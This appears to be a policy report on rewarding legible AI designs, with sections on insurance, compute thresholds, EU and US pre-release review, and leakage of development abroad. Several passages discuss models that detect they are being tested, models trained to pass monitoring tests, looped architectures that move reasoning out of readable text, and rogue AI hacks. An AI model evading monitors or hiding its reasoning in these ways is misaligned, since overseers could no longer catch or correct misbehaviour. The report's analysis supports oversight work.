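No public description of these policies mentions a lower price for a readable architecture or for access to a model's reasoning. Their terms depend on tests, performance and controls, though private contracts may include other terms. Readable reasoning could help a developer find and fix faults before an audit, but an opaque agent that passes the same simulations also qualifies, even if it passes partly because it detects that it is being tested.

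### Evidence from inside the model

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors and certifiers need evidence of which internal parts of a model cause which behaviour, as well as observations of its behaviour, because a model can give acceptable answers for unacceptable reasons. An investigator could, for example, switch off one part and check whether the behaviour disappears.

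Under one proposal, insurers could measure how robust a model's safety-critical circuits are, how many unrelated concepts share the same neurons in its decision-making layers, and whether known patterns of deception are present. Developers would design for this from the start, building models with separable parts and permanent records that link each decision to the circuits behind it. If insurers relied on these measurements, developers would have a direct financial reason to build models that can be measured this way.

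Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the methods need a lot of computing and expert labour and don't yet scale to leading models. Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour. They warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing account of a model gives auditors false confidence but fails under scrutiny. They recommend starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models.

An insurer also faces the problem of converting a measurement into a price. Suppose opaque models produce a claim in 2% of policy-years and legible ones in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, an insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years of each kind. Thousands of policies on one popular model wouldn't be enough, because the insurer would learn more about that model than about legible designs in general. By the time it had insured enough different models,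 developers would probably have replaced most of them.

Past claims also give little guidance on how large a loss might be. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Trout considers the shortage of data less serious, because insurers can test AI systems cheaply and already know what a lawsuit costs. He cites nuclear insurers, who in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years. That was roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000. Experts can evidently price a new risk with few past accidents to study. But nuclear engineers understood how a reactor worked far better than anyone understands a large language model, so the example also supports Sengupta and colleagues' case for looking inside AI models.

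Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require incident reports and audits than wait for insurers. CSIS, whose report was funded by a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, also puts an incident database first. The database would help insurers price legibility only if each report recorded the model's architecture and whether anyone could read its reasoning before the accident.

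### Compulsory cover and the nuclear example

A developer doesn't have to buy insurance from an outside insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive has little independence, so it is unlikely to demand a design its parent doesn't want. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as they do for nuclear operators.

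Compulsory cover would bring in an outside party with money at stake, and would keep safer developers from leaving the pool. It would also make premiums larger, so a smaller percentage discount would be enough (only 20% at $2 billion of cover in the earlier table). But a law can't make insurers price legibility well, and it would stop development if nobody sold the required cover. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers coverage limits in the billions achievable by 2030, provided the industry first builds shared data, standards and monitoring.

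The hardest losses to insure are those that hit many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If all the businesses use one model and lose the money only when it fails, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. At a 10% return, holding $10 billion in reserve would cost $1 billion a year, ten times the expected claims.

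Nuclear power posed a similar problem, which the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed with layers of coverage. CSIS describes a system in which each operator carries private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after a large accident, and the federal government provides a backstop beyond both. It cites a proposal for AI with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would have to cover $9.5 billion of a $30 billion disaster.

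The backstop could weaken developers' incentive to be careful, because they would no longer bear the largest losses. The industry layer could restore some of that incentive. If five developers shared the $20 billion equally, one company's accident would cost each of its rivals $4 billion, so they would have good reason to ask whether anyone could inspect its models.

Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could set design standards for all of them. Insurers are exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, so a mutual might avoid some of the legal risk developers would face if they agreed on designs directly, though it couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. It could charge more for models its inspectors couldn't read, even before it had enough claims to calculate exactly how much more to charge.

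A backstop was easier to organise for nuclear power than it would be for AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Lawmakers would have to define in advance which failures triggered an AI backstop and who certified them. Readable records could help establish whether thousands of losses came from one faulty model or from unrelated mistakes by the companies that used it.

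## Compute thresholds and review before release

Developers have extra legal duties for any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Training computation is a convenient measure for lawmakers, but today's thresholds don't depend on how legible a model is. Lawmakers could give legible models a higher threshold, less paperwork or a faster review.

### Where the thresholds are

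Compute thresholds are set in numbers of operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) and almost ten months to perform 10²⁶.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
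| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report the worst incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Union has two compute thresholds. Developers of models above 10²³ operations have transparency and copyright duties, according to CSET. The AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", though a developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results or number of users. The Act's criteria for doing so don't include legibility.

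The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law has companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while the government checks their claims. The report says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Congress could still override the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks but stop states from regulating AI model development for three years.

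SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing Astra without risk assessments it had promised. Under the same requirement, California could hold a company to a published promise to keep its models' reasoning readable. But companies write their own frameworks, so the law also gives them a reason to promise little.

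### How thresholds affect legible designs by accident

A law that never mentions legibility can still make a legible design more or less attractive. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of training compute is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Suppose an opaque model takes 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Adding a concept module that needs 4% more compute would bring the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁵. The legible version would then be subject to all the systemic-risk duties, none of which would apply to the opaque version, because the law would count the compute used for legibility as a sign of greater risk.

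A smaller model that reasons for longer could benefit instead, because most of its extra computing happens when people use it, which the thresholds don't count.

Compute thresholds could favor opaque architectures that train efficiently. Suppose a legible model needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a model with recurrent depth reaches the same capability with 0.9 × 10²⁶. California's threshold would cover only the legible model. A developer could also make the recurrent model deeper without adding training compute by increasing the number of loops after training, as researchers did with Huginn.

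### Two models with the same compute

Suppose a developer trains two 60-layer models on 20 trillion tokens each. Model A has 300 billion parameters and runs its layers once per token. Model B has 75 billion parameters and runs its layers four times per token, so both models take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. But B can do 240 layers of work in sequence before it writes anything, compared with 60 for A.

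The same basic duties apply to both models in Europe because they are above the threshold there. Neither model has any duties attached to it in California or New York, where both are below the thresholds. B's greater depth doesn't affect whether it crosses any of these thresholds.

Now suppose a regulator introduces a legibility test. To pass, a model must have a depth of no more than 100 layers, and a monitor reading its reasoning must catch at least 90% of the misbehaviour that testers plant. A passes and B fails. The regulator could reward A in several ways:

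| Reward for passing | What A owes | What B owes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rises from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | No systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| Lighter file | A standard safety report, updated once a year | The same report every six months, plus evidence that overseers can catch misbehaviour without readable reasoning |
| Faster review | A 10-day wait before release | A 30-day wait before release |

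The higher threshold is the crudest reward because it excuses A from duties unrelated to legibility, such as protecting its model from theft. A thief could misuse a stolen model just as easily if its reasoning were readable. The reward would also be temporary, because if a developer's training compute triples every year, its models will outgrow a fivefold allowance in about a year and a half (ln 5 ÷ ln 3). And the European threshold is meant to identify highly capable models, but a legible design doesn't make a model less capable.

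A lighter file or a faster review would reward the developer at every release:

*yearly saving = releases a year × (saving on the file + days saved × extra profit a day)*

Suppose the developer releases two models a year, the lighter file saves $5 million each time, and each new model earns $1 million a day more than the one it replaces. With 20 days saved per release, the developer gains $50 million a year. That would cover the $20 million a year its narrow legible design costs, but not the $200 million a year for longer reasoning in all its work. Most of the gain comes from the shorter wait, so a government that doesn't make developers wait can offer much less.

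### What developers tell the AI Office

The EU lets developers release models without waiting for approval. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer of a systemic-risk model gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

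The model report describes the architecture in general terms and justifies the developer's view that the risks are acceptable. It also has to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

The report must also explain material changes in the overall risk. The code's examples include new architectures that make models substantially more capable or efficient, and a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans". Model B's developer might have to report both. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but must file an interim report that includes this information. Developers must also keep a detailed description of the architecture for the AI Office and give independent evaluators free access to the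 model's chain of thought, if it has one.

The code sets no penalty for making a model less legible. Developers may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their safeguards. Less readable reasoning should therefore make a release harder to justify, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. It proposes a public list of judgements behind safety claims that developers would have to disclose, such as when to stop testing. The decision to give up some readability for better performance would be a sensible addition to that list.

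The code already lets a model's design affect which requirements apply to it. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, creates no materially different risks and has no known architectural differences likely to increase the risk materially. The developer then doesn't have to give outside evaluators the usual free access, publish a summary of the model report or update the report every six months. A cheaper version of Model A with the same design could qualify, but a looped version might not, because its extra depth could make it harder to monitor.

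This exemption doesn't help developers of the most capable new models, since a model that is meaningfully more capable than its predecessor can't qualify. The AI Office could let a more capable model keep part of the lighter file if outsiders confirmed that it was as easy to monitor as its predecessor.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could use these powers to run the same monitorability tests on every developer's models. The results would be comparable, unlike those in companies' own reports. Companies may also find it hard to justify opaque models by pointing to their rivals. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office discussed clauses that let a developer consider following competitors who release unsafe models. The office said developers could use these clauses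 only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence.

### Interpretability duties for high-risk uses

Other parts of the AI Act deal with interpretability directly, but whether they apply depends on how people use a system, not how much compute went into it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override or stop it. When certain decisions significantly affect people, Article 86 gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

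Articles 14 and 86 probably don't require a legible design. Article 14 refers to whatever interpretation tools are available, so a developer could add an explanation tool to an opaque model. Article 86 may be weaker than American credit law, which requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers delayed the main deadline by 16 months (Brinsa, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably won't have much effect before the new dates either.

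The rules could eventually influence developers of general-purpose models through their customers. A company that builds a hiring tool will have to meet Article 13 itself, so it might prefer Model A to Model B. Until the rules apply, it has less reason to pay extra for A.

### American review before release

The United States has no general licensing law for AI models, but in 2026 the federal government began to influence when companies could release them. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open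 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

A 30-day review could include a legibility grade. Officials could estimate a model's depth from its design documents before the developer finished training it. Once they had access to the model, they could run monitorability tests like OpenAI's. Most of this testing could be automated, but the government would need the model's raw reasoning as well as its answers.

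Developers might take part even though the framework is voluntary. At the hypothetical $1 million a day, losing a model for 19 days, as Anthropic did, would cost about as much as waiting 20 extra days for review. If the government promised a 10-day wait for legible models and a 30-day wait for others, the reward would be roughly the same as in the earlier example.

A developer has to know about any reward for legibility before it chooses an architecture. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. A developer can't design a model to meet secret criteria, and it may decide that good relations with officials matter more than readable reasoning.

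Reviewers may also care mainly about risks other than loss of control, such as whether a model can help criminals write malicious software. They will learn more about that by testing what the model can do than by reading its reasoning. Faster review for legible models would make most sense for the part of the review that concerns loss of control. A legible model with dangerous hacking abilities should still wait for the rest of the review.

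### Capable models below the threshold

These rewards don't matter to a developer whose models stay below the threshold. In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, not just more compute.

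The most capable models may still be above the threshold. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, points out that McCandlish's statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. But a law that covers only a company's largest models gives the company no reason to make its other models legible, even if customers use those for much of their work.

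Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The change would help only for a while, because if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years.

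McCandlish also said that regulation failed to cover the Hugging Face attack because it relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because California officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's requirements for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under those requirements, an incident involving loss of control generally has to cause death or injury. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) found that the same attack was reportable in Europe, though future ones might not be. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

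Pachocki proposes an alternative threshold based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR researcher calls this a better basis than compute alone, because much of the progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But Kaplan notes that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and can also affect monitorability.

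Under Pachocki's plan, developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Legibility would be a condition for going further, which is a much stronger incentive than less paperwork. But each developer would make the promise individually and could choose a condition that was easy to meet. A law could instead apply when a model passed a threshold for compute, perplexity or dangerous capabilities, whichever came first, and use a legibility test to decide how much to require of the developer.

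### Putting an architecture into law

Any such test needs a legal definition, and small differences in wording could change which models pass.

| Possible definition of a less legible model | What it would wrongly include | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same layers more than once | Every ordinary transformer, which reruns its layers for each new token | A very deep model whose layers are all different |
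| Runs the same layers more than once per token | A shallow model that loops twice through 20 layers | A looped model whose developer makes tiny changes to the parameters for each pass |
| Has an opaque serial depth above a set limit | A deep model that still writes down its important reasoning | A shallow model that writes gibberish |
| Lets a monitor miss more than a set share of planted misbehaviour | A legible model tested with a poor monitor | A model trained to pass the test |

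The last two definitions are better because they are closer to what overseers need. A regulator could use both, as in the example with Models A and B. A developer would then have to get around the depth limit and the monitoring test at the same time.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (George Washington Law Review, 2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine why AI rules can fail. They ask whether complying with a rule would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone can comply at all. Some proposals need technology that doesn't exist. For example, lawmakers have proposed compulsory watermarks for AI output, but experts dispute whether anyone can reliably watermark text. Other proposals rely on words such as "fairness", which have several technical meanings that can conflict.

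The meanings of legibility can also conflict, because training a model to write clearer reasoning can make the text less faithful to how the model reached its answer. A law that required "readable" reasoning might reward a change that a law requiring "faithful" reasoning would penalise.

A depth limit is feasible but may do little to reduce harm, while a monitoring test targets the harm more directly but is harder to standardise. Guha and colleagues add that disclosure works only if the agency has the expertise to decide what information it needs and verify what companies provide. An agency without that expertise would have to accept a developer's own figure for its model's depth.

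Legislators could state the goal in the law and let a technical agency write and update the test. California already plans something similar. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027. The agency would need to announce changes well in advance, because a developer that feared losing its faster review halfway through a training run would have less reason to choose a legible design.

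## Whether legibility rules would move development elsewhere

A legal test for legibility binds only the developers that a government can reach. States could require paper ballots with no risk that elections would move abroad, but AI developers sell worldwide, can rent computing power in many countries and compete with companies that a rule might not cover. Opponents of a binding rule argue that it would mainly benefit those competitors.

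### How a rule could backfire

If the United States required legible models, and this made American models more expensive or slower to improve, some customers would switch to foreign models, leaving American developers with less money for their next ones. Researchers who wanted to work on the most capable architectures would take jobs abroad, and investors would pay for training runs in countries without the rule. Opaque models might end up more widely used than before, in places where American officials could neither inspect them nor influence their design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe policymakers as torn between losing ground to China and risking disaster, and hope tax credits would spare them that choice.

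Lost revenue makes the objection more serious because its effects can build up. A legible design that always needs 4% more compute keeps a developer about two weeks behind. But suppose foreign rivals triple their effective computing power every year, while American developers, with fewer sales, increase theirs only 2.8 times. After three years, the rivals would have gained a 23% advantage, putting the Americans a further ten weeks behind.

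### Rules on sale and rules on training

A developer can respond to a rule by training its models abroad, withholding them from the regulated market, making a special version for that market, or complying everywhere. Its choice depends largely on what the rule covers.

A legibility rule on training covers all models trained in the country, even those sold only abroad. A developer can escape it by training elsewhere, and foreign companies can still sell opaque models to the country's customers. If the rule instead applies to sale, it covers every model offered in the country, wherever it was trained. Developers cannot avoid this rule by moving their training, and foreign rivals have to meet the same test.

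If a rule applies to sale, the developer has to compare the other three responses. Suppose its opaque model costs $100 million to train and $400 million a year to run, and the regulated market accounts for 30% of the model's use. The table shows the first-year cost of each response in millions of dollars.

| Legible design and yearly profit from the market | Withhold | Special version | Comply everywhere |
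|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module, $150 million profit | 150 | 109 | **20** |
| Existing smaller model with longer reasoning, $150 million profit | 150 | **60** | 200 |
| Existing smaller model with longer reasoning, $40 million profit | **40** | 60 | 200 |

As in the earlier purchasing example, the developer would rather build a concept module into the whole product but offer longer reasoning only where it has to. If the regulated market isn't profitable enough, the developer leaves that market.

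A developer facing a rule on training would compare the cost of complying with the cost of moving. Moving could be slow, because a large training run needs data centres, chips, electricity and experienced staff. Lawmakers could also apply the rule to any model an American company trains, wherever it trains it. The company itself would then have to leave the United States to avoid the rule.

### Measuring leakage

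Economists have studied this problem most closely in climate policy, where a carbon price may lead factories to expand in countries without one. They measure it as:

*leakage rate = increase in emissions elsewhere ÷ reduction at home × 100%*

If a country cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and this causes an increase of 27 million tonnes abroad, leakage is 27%. The world's emissions still fall by 73 million tonnes.

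*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies. In 25 of the studies that used economic models to predict leakage, estimates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Leakage can be negative if a carbon price leads companies to develop cleaner technology that then spreads abroad. Studies of carbon markets after they opened found that some investment moved out of regulated areas in Europe and China, but results for trade in goods were mixed.

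Those studies may have found little leakage partly because carbon prices were low or had loopholes. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) therefore examined energy prices, which have varied much more, in 21 sectors across 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. When a sector's energy price rose by 10%, its emissions fell by about 5% and the carbon in its exports by about 3%, but the carbon in imports hardly changed. This suggests producers lost customers abroad more readily than at home. Misch and Wingender concluded that leakage varied between countries and could be larger than earlier estimates.

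For AI, leakage would be the share of work taken away from opaque models at home that moves to opaque models abroad. Its effect on safety also depends on how dangerous the foreign models are. In the earlier liability example, an opaque model caused $80 million of harm a year and a legible one caused $10 million. Suppose a rule replaces the opaque model with the legible one, but 27% of the work moves to a foreign opaque model.

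| Harm the foreign model would cause if it did all the work, $ million | Total harm after the rule, $ million |
|---|---|
| 80 | 29 |
| 160 | 51 |
| 400 | 115 |

The rule reduces harm in the first two cases but increases it in the last, where the foreign model is five times as harmful as the opaque model it replaces. If the foreign model is more harmful than the legible one, the rule helps as long as:

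*leakage < (home opaque harm − legible harm) ÷ (foreign opaque harm − legible harm)*

In the last case, leakage would have to stay below 70 ÷ 390, or about 18%.

The carbon estimates don't carry over directly to AI. A steel buyer has to arrange shipping from abroad, while a software company may be able to switch AI models in an afternoon. The use of AI models could therefore move abroad much faster than steel production does, even if training moved slowly.

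### What companies did under European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. App developers couldn't avoid it by moving, but they could withdraw their products or never launch them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the entry of new apps by about half. Using a model of the market, it also estimated that consumers would benefit about a third less from apps in the long run.

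NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from an American economic research organisation, reports that the apps that survived the rules became less intrusive, but the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition, so some of the departures attributed to the law probably had other causes. The fall in new apps still matters for AI, because a rule could prevent products from ever being created, and nobody could count those losses. Limiting a legibility rule to the largest developers would at least spare the small companies that can least afford the paperwork.

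Some companies have applied EU rules to their products everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. In her 2020 book of that name, she argues that the effect requires a large market, a government able and willing to enforce strict rules, and rules that cover something that can't easily leave, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or uneconomical for a company to make different products for different places.

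Apple put USB-C charging ports on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU requirement, since a separate European phone would have made little sense. Privacy terms are easier to vary by region. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to customers everywhere, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe onto American terms so that the law wouldn't cover them. A concept module would be hard to vary by region, like the charging port, but longer reasoning is more like privacy terms because a developer can switch it on for only some customers.

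Companies have also delayed or restricted AI products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months later than to American ones and blamed EU competition law. In 2024 Meta's licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using its new models that could process images, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. These companies changed where they offered products, but there is little sign that they moved development. Privacy and competition law caused most of these delays and restrictions, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to rules on how developers build a model.

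### The exodus predicted for California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving the state wouldn't exempt developers, because the bill covered any developer doing business in California. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

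A year later, the governor signed SB 53, a milder law. No leading developer appears to have left California or withheld a model because of it. Developers have published the safety frameworks it requires, and after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

This is evidence against the idea that any AI law will drive developers away, but not against the prediction that SB 1047 would have done so. SB 53 mostly requires companies to write down and follow their own safety practices, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. As with the early carbon markets, there may have been little movement only because the rule was cheap to obey.

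### How much delay the American lead allows

Customers who wanted to avoid an American rule would most likely turn to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

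The earlier formula for delay can be turned around to give the largest extra cost that the lead would cover:

*compute needed for the legible design ÷ compute needed for the opaque one = g^(lead in years)*

If effective computing power grows by a factor of *g* = 3 each year, a 93-day lead corresponds to a factor of 3^(93/365), or about 1.32. An American legible design that needed 32% more compute would therefore be level with Kimi. This margin depends heavily on how researchers measure the lead.

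| Estimate of the lead over open models | Lead | Extra compute that would use it up |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | 93 days | 32% |
| The research group Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 44% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months | 44–73% |
| The same analysis, private tests | 8–10 months | 108–150% |

The larger gap on private tests may be the better guide, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, but customers can't buy them.

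A concept module that needs 4% more compute would use up about 13 days of the 93-day lead. A design that needs 50% more would cause a 135-day delay, which is longer than the lead on Raschka's measure but shorter than the lead on the private tests. A design that needs three times the compute would cause a year's delay, longer than any of these leads.

The formula may exaggerate the delay. Azhar and Petrovic (2026), in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, describe visits by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. China had about an eighth of the computing power that the United States could deploy, which implies a delay of nearly two years under the formula, but its models were only six to eight months behind. The laboratories had made up some of the difference through efficiency, and one company's improvements spread quickly to the others because they publish so much. A developer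 that had to build legible models might also find ways to use computing power more efficiently. However, Chinese companies could also learn from more advanced American models, whereas a leading company would have no better models to learn from.

A developer that lost the lead would still keep some customers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that Kimi outscored GPT-6 Astra on one independent index and cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. At the end of November, OpenAI was still earning about $50 billion a year. Customers may stay because of trust, data security or the trouble of switching, though a few months is too short to judge.

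New American chip rules could widen the lead. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences since 19 November for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If every release started that far behind and American models kept improving, the gap just before the next release would be about eight months on a six-month schedule and about 14 months on a yearly one. Other Chinese companies would probably release models between Moonshot's.

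### Chinese work on hidden reasoning

Some Chinese developers are already adopting designs that let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. In October 2025, researchers from ByteDance and several Western universities released Ouro, a family of small models that normally run their layers four times per token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most tests. It also argues that Ouro's internal steps match its final answers better than a written chain of thought does, though this would help overseers only if they could read those steps.

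On 23 November 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai added loops to its largest model, GLM-5.4. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) explains that the first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once. Each token therefore passes through 106 layers instead of 78, or 36% more. Z.ai added the loops to a model it had already trained, so developers can make a model deeper without training a new one from scratch.

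Z.ai tested the idea on a model with 30 billion parameters. The looped version used about 10% more training compute, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 19% to 30%. It also wrote 2% to 15% fewer tokens, mostly because its chain of thought was shorter. Z.ai thinks some of the reasoning moved from the text into the loops. Maier finds this plausible, but points out that the extra training could also explain it. *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, says Z.ai plans to build larger models with deeper loops.

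Raschka doubts that loops cause shorter reasoning. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he thinks stronger models simply make fewer mistakes and need to write out less of their reasoning. GLM-5.4 still tends to reason in writing for too long on some tasks. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports that at least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, apparently went to considerable trouble to make its R1 model's chain of thought easier to read.

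American companies are moving in the same direction even though they have no legibility rule to escape. Three days before GLM-5.4, the American company Thinking Machines announced a model that runs its middle layers three times per token (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). The objection tends to assume that American models would stay legible without a rule. If they would become opaque too, even a rule that pushed substantial development abroad could leave more of the world's AI legible than no rule at all.

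### Border measures, allies and China

Countries with a carbon price can charge importers for the carbon in their goods, so that home and foreign producers face the same costs. *Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026), from the American climate policy organisation C2ES, adds that such charges can encourage trading partners to adopt their own carbon prices. A legibility rule for all AI models sold in a country would similarly hold home and foreign developers to the same requirements. If every model on the American market had to pass the same test, the Chinese developer Moonshot would gain no advantage there by keeping its models opaque.

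Misch and Wingender's results suggest a weakness in this approach. If regulated producers lose sales mainly abroad, a border measure won't protect them. American developers could sell opaque versions in other countries, but that would give up much of the rule's benefit. Open weights are also hard to stop at a border, because anyone can download them. A government could regulate companies that host the models for others, but it would struggle to find every business running a copy on its own computers.

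If allied countries adopted similar rules, developers would have fewer places to move. In the studies that Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola reviewed, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered estimated leakage by about five percentage points, and border tariffs or subsidies for producers lowered it by about nine points. In one study, estimated leakage through lost competitiveness was 28% if the EU acted without China, but only 3% if China joined. The effect could be stronger for AI, because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. An agreement between those two governments would cover most frontier development, whereas the world's 38 carbon markets cover about 23% of emissions.

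Each government would need to check that the other was complying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that some AI agreements can be verified, but that others would face technical and political obstacles. It recommends research now to make checks cheaper and reduce their security risks. Depth may be one of the easier things to check in China's open models, because outsiders can calculate it from the published design. The leading American models are closed, so American companies might have to reveal more than their Chinese rivals. Neither side could easily check models that the other kept secret.

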